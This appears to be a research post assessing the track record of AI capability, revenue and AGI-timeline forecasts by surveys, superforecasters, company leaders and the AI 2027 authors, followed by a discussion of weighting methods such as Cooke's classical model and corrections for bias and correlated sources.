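| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Based on the forecasters' written explanations, Epoch AI suggests that they missed on Cybench partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests.

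The starting scores in this table include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open. This matters most for FrontierMath, where the best score had been 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's 24% was already higher than earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, so the accuracy of the 40% median is partly due to lucky timing.

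Even so, these forecasters did better than LEAP's panel, which also knew about o3. Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of *2026* was high for LEAP, but he made it in August 2025, and his deadline was a year later. In this comparison, people who follow AI closely and expect fast progress did better. But it covers only one benchmark, and within the 2025 survey, people with short AGI timelines did no better than the rest.

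### Why the questions count for less than their number

These benchmark results aren't independent, so even together they don't make an overwhelming case for a slow bias. The same improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and someone who underestimated those improvements would have been wrong on all three.

On those three XPT benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average chance of 12% to scores at least as high as the actual ones. A well-calibrated forecaster should average 50% over many questions. If the three questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 12% or lower about once in 120 tries. If a single cause decided all three, it would happen about once in eight. The experts averaged 30%, and the chance of an average that low is about one in eight if the questions were independent and three in ten if a single cause decided them all.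 Bad luck could therefore easily explain the experts' errors on these benchmarks, but it is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' errors.

There is a standard formula for larger sets. If the errors on every pair of questions have correlation *ρ*, then *n* questions are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for estimating the average error. With a correlation of only 0.1, Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions are worth about eight. He calculated that 11 or fewer events would come true only 2.5% of the time if the community's probabilities were right, but he assumed independence and warns that the real figure is higher.

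Asking a thousand people about MATH instead of a hundred gives a better estimate of what the group thinks, but it is still only one test of whether the group is right. The strongest evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks is that the pattern appeared in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, among different forecasters and on partly different benchmarks. But these periods all belong to one long run of fast progress, so they aren't fully independent tests.

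### Adoption and economic effects

Errors in forecasting AI benchmarks don't necessarily carry over to forecasts of AI's effects in the world. Epoch AI found mixed results for real-world forecasts in the 2025 survey. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion. The same forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

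LEAP's forecasts of revenue and of AI use at work were also too low. Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may have been too high. Most of *AI 2027*'s quantitative predictions were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%.

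Forecasters have recently underestimated both how much people would pay for AI and how well it would do on tests. Forecasts on Prieto's economic questions tended to be too high, but those questions came from an earlier period and were mostly about technology companies in general.

Forecasters have had little chance to be wrong about AI's effects on the economy as a whole. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. But someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have made that forecast, so its success doesn't favour either view.

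## How have insiders' predictions turned out?

Insiders' best-known predictions have mostly failed, come true late, or come true only on a generous reading. The clearest failures were about AI replacing people. But graders tend to pick famous claims, often after the outcome is known, so the record can't show how accurate insiders are in general.

### Why insiders are hard to grade

Remarks in interviews usually lack the probability and written resolution criteria that come with a platform forecast. The grader therefore has to interpret what the speaker meant, and the speaker can later offer a different interpretation.

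People also remember predictions selectively. Suppose an executive makes 15 modest predictions in a year, of which 12 come true, and five bold ones, of which one comes true. She is right on 13 of 20, or 65%, but a critic who remembers only the bold predictions will report 20%, and a press officer who remembers only the modest ones will report 80%.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, finds that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who expect impressive AI are more likely to make notable near-term predictions.

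### A fairer procedure

1. Choose a rule for which claims to include before checking any outcomes, such as every dated prediction that the heads of four named companies made in public during one year.
2. Copy the exact words, including "may" and "probably".
3. Write down the event, the threshold and the deadline. If the words allow two readings, write a test for each.
4. Record the speaker's probability, or a range if there is only a word to go on.
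5. Grade on the deadline, not before. If the claim fails, keep watching and record how late it comes true.
6. Give the grading to someone with no stake in the result.

Judging whether a prediction came true can be harder than it looks. In mid-January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* predicted, among other things, that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That summer, its author decided that this prediction had clearly failed, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

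### Six well-known claims

These six predictions don't pass step 1, because people remember them partly for how they turned out. They do show how much a prediction's apparent accuracy depends on how it is interpreted.

| Claim | Deadline | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, for all software | Late, for Anthropic's own code |
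| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, if they had to change companies' output | Met, in programming |
| Musk: AI probably smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed | True of some tasks only |
| Hinton: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Missed, for the whole job | Unclear, for reading scans |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Unclear | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
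| Yudkowsky: AI wins Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2025 | Met | Met, though he thought it unlikely |

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) drops the "may" and turns this possibility into a firm prediction by Amodei that AI will be writing all code within a year.

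If Amodei meant all software, he was wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reached the same conclusion after six months, though it noted that nobody can easily measure the share of code written by AI across industries. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) says that even a year after the prediction, Google was reporting over 30% and Microsoft around 20% to 30%.

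The charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code, for which several people have given figures.

| Date | Source | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's Claude Code | "Pretty much 100%" |
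| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% |

The first and last figures come from Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* and cover merged code, meaning code that staff have accepted into a shared code base. The October estimate, from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), also covers merged code. Fortune (2026) reported Cherny's remark. The figures probably don't all measure the same thing, because Anthropic's official figure for May is hard to reconcile with what Cherny had said four months earlier. Redwood thinks the October share would have been closer to 90% than 50% if it had included all useful code, even scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

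On merged code, Amodei's prediction did not come true by his deadline. Fourteen months after he made it, the official figure was still only "over 80%", though that could include 90%. He correctly predicted a very large rise from almost nothing, but it happened more slowly than he expected.

Redwood reads Amodei's "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, and so as roughly a 65% chance within six. That leaves 35% for what happened. Redwood's post gives a guess that a full forecast by its writer, who had expected the prediction to fail, would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one *bit*. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability, so that forecast would have put the chance of failure at a little over 70%. This is a modest penalty for Amodei, and a forecaster who says 65% should be wrong about a third of the time.

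Redwood is more worried by what Amodei said afterwards. In October 2025, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff pressed him, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood concludes that Amodei's off-the-cuff claims deserve little trust unless something more official and precise backs them up.

Graders also disagree about whether lines of code matter. Daring Fireball expected to laugh at the prediction when it revisited it a year later in *Claim Chowder* (2026), but found it plausible that AI was writing more than 90% of new lines. The post faults Amodei only for being too facile. Taylor marks the claim false, partly because the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. Redwood guesses that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce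 a lot of low-value code.

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Programmers did start handing whole tasks to agents that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a September 2025 figure of over $500 million in annualised revenue for Claude Code, but they say agents for everyday tasks like ordering food struggled to find users.

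There is much less evidence of changed output. AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks predictions, cites a METR randomised trial from July 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks and were 19% slower with AI tools. The trial tested early-2025 tools on one kind of programmer, so it doesn't settle what happened by December. Altman's sentence is almost impossible to falsify anyway because it includes the word "may".

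**Musk on smarter-than-human AI.** In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor calls this mostly false but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year or, if not, "next year for sure". By January 2026, he was saying "probably by the end of this year", according to Intelligibberish.

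So his target moved back by one year while nearly two years passed. The date got closer, but he also became less sure of 2026 as it approached, going from "for sure" back to "probably". The deadline for the 2025 claim is 31 December 2026. Anthropic has made a larger prediction with a similar deadline, that powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood worries that Anthropic will be slow to admit it if that prediction fails.

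**Hinton on radiologists.** Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this prediction as missed, citing a 17.3% rise in the number of US radiologists between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and a continuing shortage.

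Hinton's advice was clearly bad. But the site judges his prediction by whether AI had *displaced* radiologists by about 2021, while he predicted that AI would do better than them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so more radiologists could be working even if software had become better at reading some scans. A proper test would compare software with radiologists in 2021, and the site cites no such comparison. It also lists a projection, that the supply of radiologists will grow by 25.7% by 2055, as its "measured" value.

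On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an **automated research intern**, which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

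Interns need supervision, so this doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI fell short. But if agents usually need help with a day's work, it's unclear how much they need with several days' work. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result, so outsiders can say little more than that the company considers the goal met.

**Olympiad gold.** In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. AI Forecast Ledger records this as a hit for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had a bet on it with Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and doesn't work for an AI company, so his success isn't evidence of how accurate insiders are.

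He also didn't predict that it would happen. Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16% and Christiano at less than 8%. Yudkowsky's probability was at least double, so he beat Christiano by at least one bit on a log score, about the margin Redwood's author thinks he would have had over Amodei. Yet the site counts one prediction as a hit and the other as a miss, which makes them look much further apart than they were.

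### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027* contains far more checkable predictions than any executive's interviews. Outside forecasters wrote it, though one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Another, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, according to the biographies he and Kokotajlo posted with the scenario. Their record is therefore evidence about well-informed outsiders who expect AGI early, not about company leaders.

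In February 2026, they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 with a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or roughly a fifth of the predicted pace, assuming linear progress. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

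Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, which they summarised as about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They sensibly preferred the lower, category-based figure because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and they didn't want these to dominate.

The multiplier also gives a rough new date range. The scenario started in April 2025 and had AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. Dividing by 0.65 stretches that to 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

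Two of the components show how much the method leaves to the grader's judgment. METR's time horizon for software tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph, because that is what readers saw.

The other component is *uplift*, or how much AI speeds up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that uplift matters most to the scenario but was progressing at only 17% of the predicted pace. It argued that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the 17% came mostly from a revision to their estimate of uplift's starting level.

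To take invented numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, and it was later found to be 1.35. Measured from 1.3, uplift has gained 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%. But if the true starting point was 1.1, it has gained 0.25, or 83%. The scenario was wrong either way, but in the second case it was wrong mostly about the starting point rather than the speed. Any uplift figure is also a guess, because nobody observes uplift directly.

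In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again and got roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging, with 75% as its main figure. Part of the change may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power. The team also admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong about China, which hadn't merged its AI projects.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, so it could have been lenient. It doesn't seem to have been lenient with the numbers, but its verdicts on the scenario's text are more generous. It judged most of the text to be on track, including a passage about how companies train models that it concedes was already true at publication. One reader on the project's blog objected to the verdict that bioweapon capabilities "seem on track". The project had cited the higher risk levels that OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted,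 but Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out needing the stricter level. Another reader pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

Outside graders haven't produced a clearer answer. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (July 2025) found that agents were progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. Two months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the early predictions were "substantially vindicated" and only about a month late. But *AI 2027* came out in early April, so reaching its August milestones at the end of September means that five months of predicted progress took six. That is 83% of the predicted pace, a weaker result than "substantially vindicated" suggests and close to some of the *AI 2027* authors' own figures.

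### Public ledgers

Several websites now keep running lists of AI predictions. Their hit rates depend heavily on what they include.

AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". As of 4 September 2026, it had settled five of its 11 predictions and counted one of those five as a hit (20%). The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, grades its own forecasts, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

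This doesn't show that the review's writers are better forecasters than Musk or Altman, because the writers chose claims they could check within a year, while the other site chose claims that had attracted attention. Neither hit rate is informative without the probabilities given to the forecasts. A 48% hit rate shows excellent calibration if the writers gave each forecast about a 50% chance, but terrible calibration if they gave each one 90%.

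Predictions of early dates also come due first in a ledger. Musk's claim about 2025 has already proved wrong, while Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years and Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away are still pending. Ledgers therefore favour people who expect late dates, as provisional Brier scores do.

Some sites use AI to help judge predictions. AI Prophecy Index, which lists 56 predictions, labels its verdicts "AI-assisted" and advises readers to check the sources. AI Forecast Ledger had two models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its verdicts on Hinton and the Olympiad. Musk's company makes Grok, so Grok would have a conflict of interest in judging his predictions. But when The Information asked Anthropic's Claude to grade Amodei's prediction about code, Claude gave it an F.

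### Capability and deployment

These cases only partly support the idea that insiders are good at predicting what AI will be able to do and bad at predicting how the world will use it. Hinton and Altman fit this pattern, as they were wrong or at best half right about work. OpenAI's intern prediction fits too, if one accepts the company's measure. Musk's doesn't, because he was wrong about capability. Amodei's prediction depended on both, since AI had to be able to write the code and engineers had to let it.

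Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, made a larger set of predictions in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of them and finds three on track, one wrong and four too early to call or still open. The three on track are his predictions that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work, that the computing power behind them would keep growing at the same pace, and that investment would surge. The wrong one is his claim that open-source AI would fade, though it would be right on a narrower reading, because the most capable models are still proprietary.

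He also predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March, when the highest estimate was $60 billion, *How did Leopold do* (2026) called this his clearest miss. A commenter objected that mid-2026 had not arrived yet. By July, according to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion combined. The prediction therefore came true almost on time if Aschenbrenner meant the whole industry, but was still a miss if he meant a single company.

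*AI 2027* predicted much faster benchmark progress than occurred, but revenue came in ahead of its schedule. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 before he joined OpenAI, also has a mixed record. His *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, says it was almost entirely correct. But AI beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come.

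People close to the companies may have overestimated how quickly AI would replace or transform jobs, but not how much customers and investors would spend on it. This pattern comes from about a dozen claims, chosen mostly because they are well known, and whether several of them came true depends on how they are interpreted. If insiders were right about 60% of their capability claims and 30% of their deployment claims, a study would need about 40 settled claims of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if the claims were related. Nobody has yet collected that many insider claims using a rule fixed in advance.

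## How much weight should each source get?

Roughly equal weights for the main groups are a sensible starting point, because nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself and the records on other AI questions are too short to justify large differences. Correcting a source that errs in a predictable direction can matter as much as the weights, and so can counting sources that copy one another as fewer separate sources.

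### Four ways to choose weights

A weight is a source's share in an average. If a survey puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10% and an insider puts it at 75%, equal weights produce an average of 42.5%. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one source to the other changes that average by 6.5 points, a tenth of the gap between the two forecasts. If both sources gave the same forecast, shifting weight between them wouldn't change the average.

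**Equal weights** need no data, and an analyst can't adjust them to get a preferred answer. But the result still depends on how the sources are listed. Someone who lists company leaders, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus separately, then adds one entry for "surveys", gives three quarters of the weight to early dates. Equal weights also assume that every source is reliable enough to include. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which treats language models as the experts, found equal averaging competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when unreliable ones were included.

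**Past accuracy** gives very different weights depending on which questions are included. Over all 38 resolved XPT questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, which suggests weights near 50% each. But the experts gave each of the four surprising AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65. A standard rule makes weights proportional to these products, so the experts would get 98% of the weight.

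That rule treats the four results as independent. If together they provide only as much evidence as one result, the ratio falls to its fourth root, 2.8, and the experts' weight falls to 74%. Even 74% is probably too high, because choosing the most surprising results favours whoever expected more progress.

**Test questions** replace this accidental record with a set of questions that every expert answers. **Judgement** is the most common way to weight AGI forecasts. Epoch AI's staff used it in their literature review, for instance. Its main danger is that people trust forecasters who agree with them, so it helps to write down the weights before looking at the forecast dates.

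### How Cooke's classical model works

Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed the *classical model*, the best-known method based on test questions. Experts answer perhaps ten questions from their own field. They don't know the true answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a 5% value (one they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below), a median and a 95% value. The analyst then uses these answers to calculate each expert's weight.

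1. Sort the true answers into four bins: below the expert's 5% value, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% value, and above it. If the expert's ranges are accurate, the expected shares *p* are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. Measure how far the actual shares *s* are from the expected ones. With *N* questions, the distance is 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), summed over the four bins.
3. Turn the distance into a *calibration score*, the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives this probability.
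4. Calculate an *information score*, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, take an interval slightly wider than all the experts' answers and find the share *r* of it that lies in each of this expert's bins. The score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), averaged over the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, answers of 5, 50 and 95 score 0, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15.
5. Multiply the two scores, drop anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and rescale the products to add up to 100%. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its own best score on the test questions.

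Here are three invented experts who answered ten questions, before any cut-off. Their misses fall equally on the high and low sides.

| Expert | True answers outside the 5–95% range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 2 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Ines | 4 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Jonas | 6 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

Jonas's ranges are roughly half as wide as Hugo's, which doubles his information score. But the calibration score changes so quickly that it almost entirely determines their weights. In 49 studies since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts reached a calibration score of even 0.05, according to *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

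A few people can therefore get nearly all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of the nine participants, both surgical residents, got 93% of it. Their estimates of patients' risk of dying within 30 days were lower than the average participant's, which lowered the combined estimates.

An expert's weight also depends on luck. An expert with perfectly accurate ranges is about equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1. If two such experts give equally informative answers, there is about a one-in-four chance that one will get at least four times the other's weight.

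### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights have usually beaten equal weights, but mostly by giving narrower ranges, and mostly in tests that Cooke helped to run.

His early comparison covered 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes it for using the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, and for judging them by the classical model's own score. A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to score the combined forecast.

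*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions in each to set the weights. Performance weights did better in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries. With a slightly different measure and 40 older studies added, performance weights did better in 54 of 73. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the first test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

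Other researchers left out one question at a time and got weaker results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights, because it removes the evidence against whoever got that question wrong. They imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, each deserves half the weight, and their combined forecast is 50%, which is correct. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and that forecast is then scored against the omitted tail. The objection is a good one, and the same problem should affect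 Colson and Cooke's own test to some extent, which makes their 26 wins a little more impressive.

However, both favourable tests use the classical model's combined score, which rewards both calibration and narrow ranges, and performance weights scored higher only because their ranges were narrower. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration may suit someone estimating pollution levels, but they are less attractive for AGI dates, where overconfidence is already a worry.

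The gain in plain accuracy was also modest. When Cooke and colleagues compared several combined forecasts with the true answers, the typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.65 times that of performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times that of equally weighted distributions. The first figure is a 39% reduction in error (1 − 1/1.65), not the 65% they report. Switching from equal to performance weights accounts for only a small part of it, reducing error by about 12%.

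The calibration score is also less reliable when the test questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the score treats questions as independent, so one surprise that affects several questions counts against an expert several times. In simulations, a test that should fail 5% of perfectly calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them when it used the usual score. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The loss would probably be greater for test questions about AI, since one good new model can raise all the scores being forecast.

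Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify unequal weights. Cooke (2015) answers them in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* with public data on experts' performance, which he says the critics didn't use in their evaluation.

Nobody has applied the classical model to all the groups that forecast AGI. LEAP could come close by scoring its panelists on questions that resolve this year, but insiders would have to answer the same ones.

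### The case for each group

*Researchers* know how the systems work, and surveys reach many who have no stake in a frontier company. 80,000 Hours argues that their disagreement doesn't justify ignoring forecasts of early AGI, just as you wouldn't board an aeroplane if 30% of experts expected it to explode. But building AI and forecasting it are different skills, and researchers' answers aren't very consistent. In 2023, the median answer gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, although the combined HLMI forecast gave it a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047.

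*Superforecasters* are the only group whose members must have a measured forecasting record. Hadshar adds that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. Their weak forecasts of AI benchmarks count against them. Their answers to the XPT's follow-up survey were also inconsistent, as about 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The experts were inconsistent too, with figures of 36% and 61%, so this isn't a reason to prefer them.

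*Insiders* see unreleased systems. If that puts them several months ahead of everyone else, as the case of Anthropic's Mythos model suggests, their forecasts of what AI will do in the next year or two deserve extra weight. Early access is a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts for 2040, when today's unreleased systems will be long obsolete. Insiders also have money and reputations at stake, and their best-known predictions have a poor record.

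*Platform forecasters* update quickly and get regular feedback, but they have also read the other groups' forecasts, so giving them a large weight partly counts those forecasts twice.

Giving insiders more weight for early years than for later ones can produce a lower probability of AGI by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Suppose an insider gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 and 70% by 2030, while a survey gives 5% and 10%. If the insider gets 70% of the weight for 2028 and 30% for 2030, the combined probability falls from 43.5% to 28%. One solution is to average each source's probability that AGI arrives *in* a given year if it hasn't arrived already. The weights can then change from year to year without the total probability ever falling.

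### Does short-range skill carry over?

There is good evidence that some experts are better than others at estimating uncertain quantities, at least within one field and over a short period. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members, which shows how much the experts would differ by luck alone. In the real panels, the best experts did better, and performance varied more, than luck could plausibly explain.

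Skill seems to depend on the subject, though. In an early experiment by Cooke, teachers at a technical training institution did much better than their students on technical questions but about equally well on general knowledge. Someone who is well calibrated on elections may therefore have no advantage on AI.

There is much less evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Hadshar says there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields, long-range questions or events unlike anything in the past, and forecasting AGI involves all three. This can't be fixed quickly, because a 30-year forecast takes 30 years to test and the first ESPAI survey is only ten years old.

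Short-range accuracy might not help much in setting weights, even if it lasted. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who predicted early dates for HLMI were about as accurate on short-range questions as those who predicted late ones, so weighting them by their scores would barely change the combined date.

A group's record on short-range questions should move the weights only part of the way from equal to what the record suggests. If the record suggests 80% for one group and 20% for another, and you think a quarter of the measured difference carries over to AGI, the first group's weight should be 50% + ¼ × 30%, or 57.5%. The quarter is a guess, but using the full 80% assumes that all of the difference carries over, which is much less plausible.

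### Correcting a bias is different from lowering a weight

A source with a consistent bias is still useful because the bias can be corrected. If an insider's predictions reliably take twice as long to come true as he says, anyone combining forecasts should double his waiting times rather than ignore him. Sources whose errors are large and unpredictable should get less weight.

The classical model doesn't correct for an expert's consistent bias. Colson and Cooke say the word "calibration" misleads engineers, who assume that the analyst is adjusting the experts like instruments. An expert who is always early by the same factor gets a low weight, even if a correction would make her the best forecaster on the panel.

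The table below uses two invented sources, an insider whose median is the end of 2028 and a survey whose median is 2042. Doubling the time from the end of 2026 to each of the insider's dates moves his 50% date from 2028 to 2030 and his 75% date from 2030 to 2034.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, as stated | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
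| Insider, with waits doubled | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Survey | 2% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Equal weights, no correction | 14% | 27% | 43% | 58% | 73% |
| Insider's weight halved to 25% | 8% | 16% | 26% | 41% | 62% |
| Waits doubled, equal weights | 6% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

The two adjustments give almost the same answer for 2028, 16% and 15%, but diverge after that. Halving the insider's weight moves the combined median from the end of 2032 to the middle of 2038, because it shifts belief towards the survey, whose respondents think AGI could easily take until the 2040s. Doubling his predicted waits moves the median only to the end of 2034, because it corrects his timing but keeps his view that AGI is fairly close. Doing both because of the same failed predictions would count those failures against him twice.

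80,000 Hours makes an informal correction of this kind. It thinks AI progress will probably be slower than company leaders expect, but "maybe only by a few years". Adding a fixed number of years differs from multiplying the wait, because three extra years more than double a two-year wait but lengthen a twenty-year one by only 15%. The choice between the two corrections should be based on the past record, if there is enough of it.

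There isn't. Three claims that came true, or partly came true, show how unstable the factor is.

- Amodei's prediction about AI-written code had a median wait of about four and a half months. If Anthropic's code reached 90% in May 2026, it took 14 months, or about 3 times as long.
- *AI 2027*'s authors first judged that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, which stretches waits by 1.5.
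- Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction came true almost on time if he meant the whole industry, for a factor of about 1.

The typical (geometric mean) factor is about 1.65. But even if these were a random sample of one person's predictions, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 6.6. A predicted two-year wait could then last anywhere from ten months to 13 years. Because the interval includes 1, we also couldn't conclude that insiders tend to give dates that are too early. With 12 cases and the same spread, the interval would narrow to about 1.2 to 2.3.

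More cases wouldn't fix a biased selection. Leaving out claims that haven't come true yet makes the average delay look too short, and including only famous failures makes it look too long. An insider who has been embarrassed twice may also have learned to add the delay himself, in which case an analyst who adds it again will push the forecast too far back.

With so few cases, a small correction is safer than the full one. The uncorrected result is also worth showing, so that readers can see how much the correction changes it.

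### Counting sources that copy one another

Suppose *n* sources each have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. If one source's error has variance *σ*², the variance of their average is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent sources would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be equally informative:

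*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. Adding more sources with the same correlation hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here.

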